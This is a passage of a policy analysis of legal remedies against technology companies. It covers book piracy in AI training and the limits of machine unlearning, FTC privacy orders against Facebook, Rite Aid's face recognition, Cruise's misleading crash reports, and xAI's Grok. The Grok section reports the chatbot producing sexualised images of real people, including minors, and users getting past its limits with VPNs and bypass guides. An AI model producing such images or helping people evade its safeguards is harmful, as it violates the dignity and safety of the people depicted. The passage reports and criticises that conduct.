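When Mann downloaded the books, the chance that Anthropic would have to pay for them was probably well below 100%. The authors' lawyers write that Anthropic disclosed its use of LibGen and PiLiMi only during the lawsuit, after resisting their requests and shortly before the main arguments on fair use. Without a suit, the public might never have learned of it. Copyright owners also received nothing for most of the seven million copies, because many were duplicates or books without a qualifying US registration.

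Some evidence of deterrence predates the settlement. Anthropic started buying books in the spring of 2024, several months before the authors sued, and legal worries seem to have been part of the reason. But those worries did not lead it to delete the pirated files.

Utsunomiya and colleagues argued in 2026 that a developer that deletes only its source files keeps most of the gain, and this case fits their argument well. By 2026 Anthropic had lawful scans of millions of books, including every title the named authors had sued over, so it lost little by destroying the pirated copies. Any deterrent effect of the settlement would therefore come from the payment.

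### Why a model outlives its files

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. In training, a program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts each next piece of a word, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In symbols,

new weights = old weights − η × g(old weights, batch),

where g, the gradient, measures how the error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The program can discard the text after that, because the finished model runs on the weights alone.

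Reversing the training steps that the pirated books caused would not remove the books' effect on a model, because those steps also changed the later ones. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example. A pirated example with the value 8 moves the weight to 4, and a lawful example with the value 0 then moves it back to 2. Deleting the pirated file leaves the weight at 2, and subtracting the pirated example's step of 4 gives −2. Training on the lawful example alone would have left the weight at 0. A large model goes through a very long series of such steps, and each depends on all the earlier ones.

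A model may also retain the text itself. For the purposes of his ruling, Alsup accepted the authors' claim that Anthropic's models had memorised, almost word for word, books they were trained on. Other software filtered Claude's output so that users did not receive the memorised text.

### Taking the books out

The surest method is to retrain from scratch without the books. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word pieces). For 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed would need about four million hours, or around $8 million at $2 an hour. A model with ten times as many weights and five times as much text would cost about $400 million. These figures leave out staff, failed runs and the later stages of training. The cost hardly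 depends on how many books the developer removes, because it has to process nearly all the original text again.

A model retrained without the books carries no influence from them, as long as the developer does not use the old model to write or select the new training data. Proving this to an outsider is harder. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a developer could forge a training record by finding other data that would have led to practically the same weights. An inspector therefore has to check how the developer trained the model, not just the weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method in which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and commits in advance to a record of the data and its order. The inspector then reruns short stretches of training and compares the results. A developer that kept no such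 records can't create reliable ones afterwards.

A developer that plans ahead can train a model in separate parts so that data is easier to remove later. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a book, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, that takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. But a hundred books scattered at random would, on average, affect more than 19 of the 20 shards, so the saving nearly disappears unless the developer groups its doubtful sources in the same shards. The method made retraining 4.6 times faster on shopping records but only 1.4 times faster on a large image collection, where accuracy also fell slightly.

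FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses a similar idea. Data owners train separate modules on their own text, and anyone running the model can leave a module out without retraining the rest. If the records show that only one module was trained on the books, removing that module removes the books' influence. A developer worried about its book collection could build a model this way, but it would have to accept the design's limits before knowing whether anyone would sue.

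Approximate unlearning alters a finished model. A common version runs training backwards on the unwanted text, making the model worse at predicting it, while continuing normal training on other text to preserve general ability. This takes very little computing power. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich used a related method to stop a Llama 2 model from recalling the Harry Potter books. The process took about one hour on a single graphics chip, compared with more than 184,000 chip-hours for the original training.

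Later tests suggest that such methods mostly hide the information:

- Shi and colleagues tried eight methods on Harry Potter books and news articles in *MUSE* (2024). Most reduced the models' ability to recite the text, but all except one left strong statistical traces of the removal or of the text itself. Many also damaged the model's general ability, and the methods coped badly with large removals.
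- Zhang and colleagues (2024) stored the weights of unlearned models at lower precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. The models had kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After the change they showed 83%.
- Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then asked about the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

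These experiments used much smaller models than those frontier developers sell, and newer methods may do better. But it would still be hard to prove that a model had unlearned a book. An auditor who cannot extract the book has shown only that those attempts failed. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that standard tests of whether a text was in a language model's training data usually did little better than guessing. A court that accepts approximate unlearning would therefore be relying largely on the developer's word.

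### Copies and descendants

A deletion order must also define which models it covers. Exact copies are the easiest to identify, since investigators can compare digital fingerprints of files on backup drives and at the cloud companies that host the model. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so this method misses fine-tuned descendants. These are made by training the original model further, and they keep much of what it learned, even if another company now owns them.

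The FTC's narrower wording may miss a model trained on the first model's output, and such a model can inherit more than that output appears to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, though this generally worked only when both models had started from the same base model. The experiment involved preferences rather than copyrighted text, so it does not show that a model can pass on whole books this way. Still, filtering the output for obvious traces of the original may not be enough. Identifying models trained on that output would require records of where each training set came from.

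Anthropic has not published Claude's weights, so a court could in principle reach most copies through Anthropic and its business partners. Meta, which also downloaded books from LibGen, has published the weights of its Llama models. A court could order Meta to stop distributing the weights, but it could not recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### What copyright law allows a court to destroy

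Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court impound suspected infringing copies while a case is running. In its final judgment, the court may order "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies made or used in violation of the owner's rights, and of plates, moulds, film negatives and other articles that can reproduce them.

It is unclear whether a model is a copy, or an article for making copies. The Act defines a copy broadly enough to include an object from which a machine can reproduce the work. A model that can recite a novel arguably qualifies, while one that learned only general patterns from it probably does not. European courts reached different answers within a week in November 2025. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy,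 because it did not store the photographs used in training. Even if a model is a copy, a US court must also find that someone made or used it unlawfully. A court that shared Alsup's view of training would probably find that Anthropic's models were made and used lawfully.

A judge also has discretion to refuse. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the Supreme Court held that an owner who wins is not automatically entitled to an injunction. The owner must show irreparable injury and that money would not adequately compensate for it. The judge then weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Destruction under section 503 is a separate power, but it is also discretionary, and similar concerns would apply. These concerns overlap heavily with Wilf-Townsend's proposed test and would usually protect a general-purpose model.

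In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court held that publishers had infringed freelance writers' copyrights by putting their articles in electronic databases. It added that an injunction need not follow, and mentioned licensing arrangements as an alternative. The Times was a defendant in that case, but its December 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft seeks the destruction of all GPT and other language models, and training sets, that incorporate its work. The complaint included a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from Times articles nearly word for word. The Times can therefore argue that the models give infringing text to users, which the *Bartz* authors did not argue.

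In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the Times's main copyright claims against OpenAI to go forward, but he did not decide whether the newspaper could have the models destroyed. Section 503 allows destruction only as part of a final judgment, so the Times must first prove infringement and defeat OpenAI's fair use defence. It would then have to show that an injunction, output filters or payment would not be enough.

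The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling against Ross Intelligence bears mainly on that first stage. Ross had used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database, to train a competing legal search tool. It appealed before trial on two issues, whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether its copying was fair use. Neither concerned what a court should do with a model after finding infringement. Ross had also shut down in 2021, so destroying its tool would have harmed it little. Alsup, discussing the trial court's earlier decision against Ross, distinguished the case because Ross's tool retrieved court opinions rather than writing new text. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not those hearing the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. It may help other copyright owners prove infringement by a direct competitor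 without helping them get the competitor's model destroyed.

### Between payment and destruction

A court could let the developer keep the model and pay a continuing royalty. At HarperCollins's price, the works in the *Bartz* settlement would cost about $800 million a year. Users would keep the model and owners would be paid for future use, but the court would have to set a price, possibly for hundreds of thousands of books. Charging what a willing buyer would have paid only removes the developer's gain, so the order would also need a penalty for past conduct.

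Trade secret law offers another possible remedy, the head-start injunction, which bars a company from using what it took for roughly as long as it would have needed to develop the product lawfully. In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), the Ninth Circuit upheld an eight-month ban on selling curly fries that McCain had made using a misappropriated blade design. Copyright law has no express equivalent. It allows injunctions to prevent or restrain infringement, and a developer could argue that a ban meant to cancel a past advantage does neither.

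In a case like *Bartz*, the ban should last as long as it would have taken to buy and scan the books, not the three years that Anthropic waited before doing so. Suppose buying and scanning would have taken one year. If a model's remaining earnings halve every year, as in the earlier example, a one-year ban costs the developer half the model's lifetime earnings if it starts at launch, but only about 6% if it starts three years later. To remove the advantage, the judge would have to apply the ban to the company's current models and establish how much of their success came from books downloaded years before.

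The court could also order the developer to retrain within, say, nine months. It might let customers use the old model until then and hold the profits in escrow. The order would have to forbid the developer from using the old model to produce data for its replacement, and customers who had fine-tuned the old model would have to repeat that work. For the two example models above, the computing would cost between $8 million and $400 million, which may be far less than the business is worth. But if Alsup is right about fair use, the developer could buy a copy of each book for perhaps $20, scan it, train on the same text again and end up with a nearly identical model.

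## Facebook: a privacy order, a $5 billion fine and what followed

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has been under FTC conduct orders since 2012. Neither of the two orders broke up the company or stopped it from selling advertising based on users' behaviour. The FTC says Facebook violated both.

### The 2012 order and its assessor

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy. For instance, Facebook had said that apps would get only the information they needed to run, but they could reach nearly all of a user's personal data. Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law, and paid nothing. The FTC could seek a fine only if Facebook broke the new order, as the agency told a member of the public who wanted one (FTC, 2012).

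The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) was to last at least 20 years and imposed four main duties:

- Facebook could not misrepresent how private users' information was, or how far they could control it.
- Before sharing information more widely than a user's privacy settings allowed, it had to tell the user, separately from its privacy policy, and get express consent.
- It had to cut off outsiders' access to information on its servers within 30 days after a user deleted it or closed the account.
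- It had to run a written privacy programme and have an outside professional assess that programme every two years.

Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor, subject to approval by FTC staff. The first assessment went to the agency. Facebook kept the later ones and had to hand them over only if the FTC asked.

The sharing behind the Cambridge Analytica affair took place while this order was in force. Even if users restricted their posts to friends, an app that a friend had installed could collect them. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019) says that Facebook then let existing developers, including Kogan, continue for at least another year, and that some favoured developers continued into 2018. It also cites internal documents as evidence that Facebook tolerated apps that collected excessive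 data if they spent enough on advertising, and cut off those that spent less.

Facebook learned in December 2015 that Kogan had passed user data to Cambridge Analytica, but PwC's report for the two years to February 2017 still found Facebook's privacy controls effective.

The wording of the order explains much of this failure. The assessor had to describe Facebook's controls, explain why they suited the company and certify that they gave "reasonable assurance" of privacy. It did not have to test whether Facebook's statements to users were true or whether users had consented to the sharing. If one control were an employee's review of every new app, for example, the assessor could confirm that the reviews took place without asking whether any app should receive friends' data. Kogan's app collected the data through a channel that Facebook had built for developers, so it could do this without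 any control failing.

The order also exempted sharing "initiated by another user" from the consent rule, as long as it stayed within the settings of the user whose information was shared. Facebook could argue that a friend who installed an app had initiated the sharing.

A demanding assessor could still have raised the problem, because the programme had to address foreseeable risks of unauthorised disclosure. But Facebook chose and paid the assessor, and Chopra doubts that such firms are independent enough of the companies they check.

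### What the 2019 settlement added

On 24 July 2019 the government announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order. The fine was nearly 20 times the previous record for a privacy or data security penalty, according to a law firm's summary (Hunton 2019). The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists allegations that Facebook misled users about their control over their data, misled them about what outsiders could see, and failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme.

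The FTC announced "a modified corporate structure", but most of the new 20-year order regulates conduct.

| Part of the order | What it requires | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | Facebook documents the privacy risks of new products and the safeguards it considered | Conduct |
| App developers | Developers justify the data they collect, and Facebook cuts off those that do not | Conduct |
| Specific data | Facebook gets consent for some face recognition and limits its use of phone numbers | Conduct |
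| Certification | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, certifies compliance every quarter | Conduct, with personal liability |
| Independent assessor | An outsider reviews the privacy programme and can alert the board and the FTC | Conduct, with monitoring |
| Privacy committee | Independent directors receive briefings on the programme and the assessments | Structural |

The committee is the only part of the order that changes a governing body. The FTC (2019) said it would increase accountability at board level, but it has little power. Chopra pointed out that it cannot veto a management decision or set the privacy programme's budget.

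The committee's independence from Zuckerberg was also limited. He controlled nearly 60% of the shareholder vote, which was enough to decide who sat on the board, including the directors who nominated the committee's members. He could not remove a member mid-term on his own, because that required two-thirds of the vote.

The product reviews have a similar weakness. Facebook was planning to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram, which would let it combine more information about each user. The order required it to describe the risks, any consent it would seek and the alternatives it had rejected, but then let it go ahead without reducing the risks. Chopra compared this to ordering carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seat belts instead of installing them.

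### The dissents and the majority's reply

Chopra's main objection was that Facebook broke the 2012 order because its advertising business gave it an incentive to collect data, and the settlement did not change that incentive. He also objected to the release, in which the FTC gave up all claims that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, including claims about violations it had not discovered. Such a release benefits a company that hides violations during an investigation. The release also protected Facebook's officers and directors, and Chopra noted that the majority cited no sworn testimony from Zuckerberg.

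Slaughter, the other dissenter, did not expect the settlement to deter Facebook and would have taken the company to court, MIT Technology Review reported.

The three commissioners in the majority thought a trial would have produced less than the settlement. Chairman Joe Simons told reporters that years of litigation would probably have won "far less" relief, according to Next TV's *FTC's Simons*. Wilson (2019) said in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* that the agency had no legal power to remove Zuckerberg, so it put "speed bumps" in his way. For example, a false certification could expose him to criminal penalties. She argued that relief had to be tied to the violations in the complaint, and that general limits on collecting data were a matter for Congress.

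Wilson's argument is a fair answer to anyone who wanted the FTC to abolish behavioural advertising, but a weaker one to Chopra's narrower proposal. Chopra noted that the agency's own rules allowed it to reopen the 2012 order and add limits on data use, subject to review by an appeals court. The FTC tried this four years later, and the litigation since then suggests that Simons had reason to worry about delay.

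### How large was $5 billion?

Facebook's revenue in 2018 was $55.8 billion, so the fine came to about 9% of a year's revenue, or 33 days of sales.

Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked, and Fortune (2019) reported a further rise of 1.1% on the day of the settlement. The company was worth a little under $600 billion, so the 1.1% rise added about $6 billion, more than the fine. The fine may still have cost shareholders money, because Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion and the price already reflected much of it. The rise suggests that investors had feared something worse, perhaps real limits on advertising.

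Whether the $5 billion fine deters violations depends on how much Facebook gained from them, and the majority published no estimate. Chopra thought the gain was probably well above $5 billion. He contrasted the settlement with the FTC's 2012 case against Google for violating an order, in which the penalty was $22.5 million and Google's estimated gain was $4 million.

By the earlier rule, a $5 billion fine would deter a company in Facebook's position only from violations worth less than $1 billion if it expected a one-in-five chance of being caught. Facebook took in about $107 billion from 2013 to 2017, so practices that raised its revenue by 1% would have brought in about $1 billion. Nobody outside the company can say whether friends' data added 1% or 10% to revenue, but developers wanted the data, and their apps kept people on Facebook.

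### The 2023 proposal

A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020 and warned Facebook of a harsher penalty if it broke the law or the order again. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that it had done so. The new assessor had reported deficiencies in the privacy programme. The agency also accused Meta of misleading parents about whom their children could contact in its Messenger Kids app, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Asks Appeals Court to Tell FTC it Cannot Reopen Privacy Case* (2023).

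The FTC proposed to rewrite the order so that Meta could not profit from the data of users under 18, rather than ask for another fine. MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reports that the terms would stop Meta from using that data to target advertising or feed its algorithms. Meta also could not launch new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses. These terms would go much further than the 2019 order, which mainly required Meta to document its choices.

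Meta has not had to follow any of them, because it challenged the FTC's power to change the order. In one of its two cases, Meta argues that the FTC's procedure is unconstitutional, partly because the agency both prosecutes and decides the case. In March 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to halt the proceeding, which it called the "third round" of a long dispute (D.C. Circuit, 2024). The trial court paused Meta's suit in June 2025, and it was still pending a year later, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026).

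The other case depends on how the lawyers structured the 2019 settlement. The court's order was five pages long, and the detailed duties were in an attachment that the FTC later issued as its own order. If the attachment is only an FTC order, the agency can argue that its ordinary power to modify its orders applies. If it is also part of the court's order, Meta can ask the court to stop the agency from changing a settlement that the court approved.

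Meta and the FTC each have a reasonable argument about whether the agency can modify the order itself. At a hearing, Meta's lawyer said the company had agreed that the 2012 order could be modified, but had not agreed to this for its replacement (FTC, 2024). The commissioners decided that they had the authority to modify it anyway. In a concurrence, Andrew Ferguson distinguished modifying an order from enforcing one, which only a court can do. But in May 2025 the D.C. Circuit held in *United States v. Facebook, Inc.* (Randolph, 2025) that the replacement, which was attached to the court's order, was part of that order. It sent the case back for the trial court to consider Meta's objections.

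In April 2026 the government argued that Meta knew when it settled that the law lets the FTC modify its orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that Meta's lawyer told the judge that only his court had jurisdiction over the settlement. More than three years after the FTC proposed the limits on minors' data, no court has decided whether the agency can impose them.

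State governments got changes for young users sooner. In August 2026, days into a trial, Meta agreed to pay a total of $17 billion to nearly all US states and territories over claims that its apps were addictive and that it had unlawfully collected children's data. Smalley (2026), in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*, reports that Meta must limit under-18s to two hours a day and offer them a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. The payment is about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion, a proportion close to that of its 2019 fine.

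### The shareholders' suit

The FTC's release left Zuckerberg and the other directors open to claims from shareholders, who sued them in Delaware on the company's behalf to recover $8 billion in fines and costs. The shareholders claimed that the directors had failed to make Facebook obey the 2012 order and had overpaid the FTC to spare Zuckerberg personal liability. Jeffrey Zients, a former director, testified that the board had not been trying to protect Zuckerberg, according to LeadingAge Ohio's *Trial Begins as Meta Investors Try to Recoup $8 Billion* (2025).

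The parties settled on the second day of the trial, in July 2025, before Zuckerberg testified, so the judge never ruled on what the directors knew or why they agreed to the $5 billion fine. The parties later disclosed that Meta would receive $190 million, about 2.4% of what the shareholders had sought. The suit shows that directors can be sued personally when their company breaks a consent order, but a settlement of this size is a modest warning to the directors of a company as large as Meta.

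### Deterrence, evasion and secret reports

The 2012 order failed to stop the kind of conduct that had led to it. Facebook's 2014 announcement gave users reason to believe the sharing had ended, yet favoured developers kept their access, which also looks like evasion. But Facebook settled both times without admitting a violation, and no court has tried the FTC's claims. The evidence about the 2019 order is weaker still, because the FTC's 2023 allegations remain unproven.

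The effect on other companies is equally uncertain. Twitter, which had been under an FTC order since 2011, targeted advertising using phone numbers that people had given for security. The FTC accused Facebook of the same practice in 2019. Twitter stopped that September, two months after Facebook's settlement, and later paid $150 million. The settlement may have prompted Twitter to check its own practices, or the timing may be a coincidence.

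The public has seen PwC's assessments only in redacted form and knows of the later assessor's findings mainly through the FTC. Outsiders cannot tell how many products Meta changed or abandoned after a privacy review, or whether the new assessor found more problems because Meta's programme had got worse or because the assessor looked harder. Better records might settle some of these questions. Passages that could reveal security weaknesses should be redacted, and the rest of the assessments should be published.

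Yuan and Swift (2026, *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening of $5bn privacy*) report that the FTC's proceeding could bar Meta from training AI on minors' data. PwC's experience suggests how to draft an assessor's duties for an AI developer. An assessor who only confirms that the developer reviews its datasets may never notice that it trained a model on data it was forbidden to use. An order should require the assessor to pick datasets from the training records, trace each to a licence or consent, and report the results directly to the regulator.

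## Restrictions on use: Rite Aid, Cruise and Grok

A lawfully trained model can still do harm once people use it. Shop staff may act on a face recognition system's mistakes, a driverless car may injure someone, and a chatbot may turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual one. Deleting the training data would not prevent these harms. Authorities have mostly responded with conduct remedies that limit where and how a company may run the system.

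### Rite Aid's watchlist

From 2012 to 2020 the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint (2023), Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, often from poor-quality images, and trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The system compared camera images of customers with the list. When a match's confidence score passed a threshold, employees got an alert on their phones, generally without the score, so they couldn't tell a strong match from a weak one. For most people on the list, Rite Aid told employees to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

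Many of the mistakes should have been easy to notice. In the eight months to July 2020, the system sent more than 5,000 alerts to stores more than 100 miles from the store that had put the person on the list. One photo set off more than 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 stores. Employees called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a photo of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy before using it. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not.

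Rite Aid settled in December 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's order banned it from using face recognition in its stores and online shops for five years and set conditions for any later use. Rite Aid would have to test the system every year in realistic conditions, measure whether its errors affected one race or sex more than others, and tell people when it put them on a watchlist. At least once a month, it would have to find and remove photos that had caused two or more false alerts. The first of these reviews would probably have removed the photo with 900 alerts. If Rite Aid had reason to think the system was causing substantial harm that it couldn't promptly fix, it would have to switch the system off. The 2019 Facebook order, by comparison, let Facebook go ahead once it had written the risks down.

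These are good conditions, but Rite Aid never used them. The company said it had stopped using the technology more than three years before the settlement, according to The Record. It had also filed for bankruptcy that October. The FTC could still sue, because bankruptcy does not halt government actions to enforce regulations, but the order needed the bankruptcy court's approval. A federal court entered it in February 2024. Rite Aid came out of bankruptcy that September and filed again in May 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* (Bacon, 2025) reported that its last 89 stores closed in October 2025. The five-year ban therefore applied to a working pharmacy chain for about nineteen months, and it prohibited technology the chain had stopped using in 2020.

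The FTC did not fine Rite Aid. An FTC spokesperson attributed this to the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling, Retail Dive reported. The ruling is only part of the explanation, because the FTC also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 order on data security, and such a violation can bring a penalty. But a fine on a bankrupt company comes largely out of what its creditors would otherwise recover, so it would have done little to punish whoever ran the watchlist.

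The order did not bind the two vendors that supplied the software, so both could keep selling the same product to other shops. One vendor's contract had disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications. The conditions for later use might have affected vendors indirectly, since Rite Aid could have hired only suppliers that agreed to provide the information it needed to assess the risks. But one bankrupt customer has little bargaining power. A rule covering every retailer would put much more pressure on a vendor that refuses to vouch for its own accuracy.

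Lee argues that the order's clause on deleting images and models took nothing from Rite Aid, which was not in the business of developing models, and did not address the real wrong. Rite Aid chose which neighbourhoods to watch, and its employees chose how to treat the people the software flagged. Even a perfectly accurate system would have put non-white customers under more surveillance. Lee is right about the models, but deleting the watchlist is easier to defend, because Rite Aid generally kept the photos indefinitely and a later owner could have loaded them into a new system.

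### Cruise's permits

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met California officials the next day. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials but had trouble with the internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

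On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test cars without a human safety driver and to serve the public, but left in place its separate permit to test with a safety driver. Its two main grounds were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The state's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars.

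The federal response took almost a year. ArentFox Schiff's *Cruise Agrees to Consent Order with NHTSA* explains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires operators of automated cars to report crashes, with deadlines that depend on how serious the crash is. Two of Cruise's reports left out the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to a consent order that required it to pay a $1.5 million penalty, report regularly on its operations and produce a plan for better crash reporting, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024). The order was to last two years, and NHTSA could extend it by a year. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith.

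Less than two months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. It paid $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, a deal in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps its promises. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

Cruise and GM took many of the most expensive steps themselves, so regulators were not solely responsible for closing the company down.

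| Date | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits in California | State regulators |
| 26 October 2023 | End of driverless service in all other states | Cruise |
| November 2023 | Recall of all 950 cars for a software update | Cruise, during a federal investigation |
| November and December 2023 | Departure of the chief executive, dismissal of nine other executives, loss of about a quarter of the staff | Cruise and GM |
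| September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and reporting duties | NHTSA and Cruise, by agreement |
| November 2024 | $500,000 fine and deferred prosecution | Prosecutors and Cruise, by agreement |
| December 2024 | End of funding for robotaxis | GM |

The two federal penalties totaled $2 million, too little to explain why GM left a business on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. The suspension is a more plausible cause. GM said that expanding the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market, and the suspension had made both problems worse. Waymo, Google's sister company, kept its California permits and by the autumn of 2024 was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week. Cruise was still restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas that September, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5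 Million Penalty*.

But expense alone has ended such projects before. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022, though no regulator forced them to. California's suspension had no fixed end, and Cruise could have got its permits back by satisfying the DMV. The suspension probably brought GM's decision forward, but it is unclear whether GM would have stayed without it.

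The case also shows a problem with relying on permits. Regulators learn about most failures from operators, who have a reason to leave things out if they could lose their permits. Suppose an honest crash report leads to a one-month suspension, and a misleading one leads to twelve months if the regulator finds out. Honesty then gives the shorter expected suspension only if the chance of discovery is above one in twelve, or about 8%. If the regulator would impose twelve months either way, an operator interested only in keeping its permit would always do better to hide the crash. Regulators therefore have to respond much more harshly to a false report than to the accident itself. Cruise's $500,000 fine was small, but the DMV treated misrepresentation as a separate ground for suspension, which may have been a stronger warning to other operators.

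### Grok's limits, and who tested them

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days, according to estimates in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. By then, X had produced three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, none of which assessed Grok.

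xAI limited the tool in stages. It first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. A few days later it extended the limits to everyone and said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports a narrower promise, that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal. A limit of that kind works only if the software knows where the user is, and a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, defeats it.

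Reuters tested the limits in January. Its reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and colleagues, and often told Grok that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the middle of the month and 29 of 43 (67%) near the end. With so few requests, the fall could be due to chance. Competing chatbots refused similar requests, so stricter limits were technically possible. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) still cited Reuters' finding in October.

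In June the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly. The guides suggest that people could still make new deepfakes, which is a separate failure from leaving old ones online.

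These tests were possible because outsiders can see whether a company is following a restriction on use. A reporter with an account can check in an afternoon whether Grok will undress someone in a photo, but nobody can check that way whether Clarifai deleted a model.

Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by 12 January, before xAI announced its wider limits. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised safeguards. Indonesia said it could block Grok again if the violations returned. Between those dates, Reuters ran its second round of tests and got sexualised images from two-thirds of its requests. Its reporters were in Britain and the United States, so the filters in South-East Asia may have been stricter. Still, both governments would have had better grounds for restoring access if they had published their own tests.

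The UK regulator, Ofcom, chose to investigate first, opening a case on 12 January and announcing that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in October, with no provisional finding and no published test results. Ofcom did find a problem unrelated to the Grok reports that had prompted the investigation. Some users who had not proved their age could see pornography on X, which X fixed at once.

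The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January. Heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported that the Commission saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly tried to improve its filters. Reuters began its second round of tests on 27 January. On 3 December, more than ten months later, Vergnolle was still waiting for the investigation's outcome. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week, but she doubts that new rules are the best way forward when the EU has yet to enforce its existing ones. Her doubt is reasonable, although a ban on a type of product may be easier to enforce than a general duty to assess risks, because the regulator only has to show what the tool does.

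The financial threat to xAI is modest so far. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a stock market filing. That is less than 0.1% of the combined company's $1.25 trillion valuation in the merger. The scandal may have brought in business. Vergnolle links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If they are right, a penalty has to outweigh the value of the publicity as well as any other gain.

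### Why losing access works quickly

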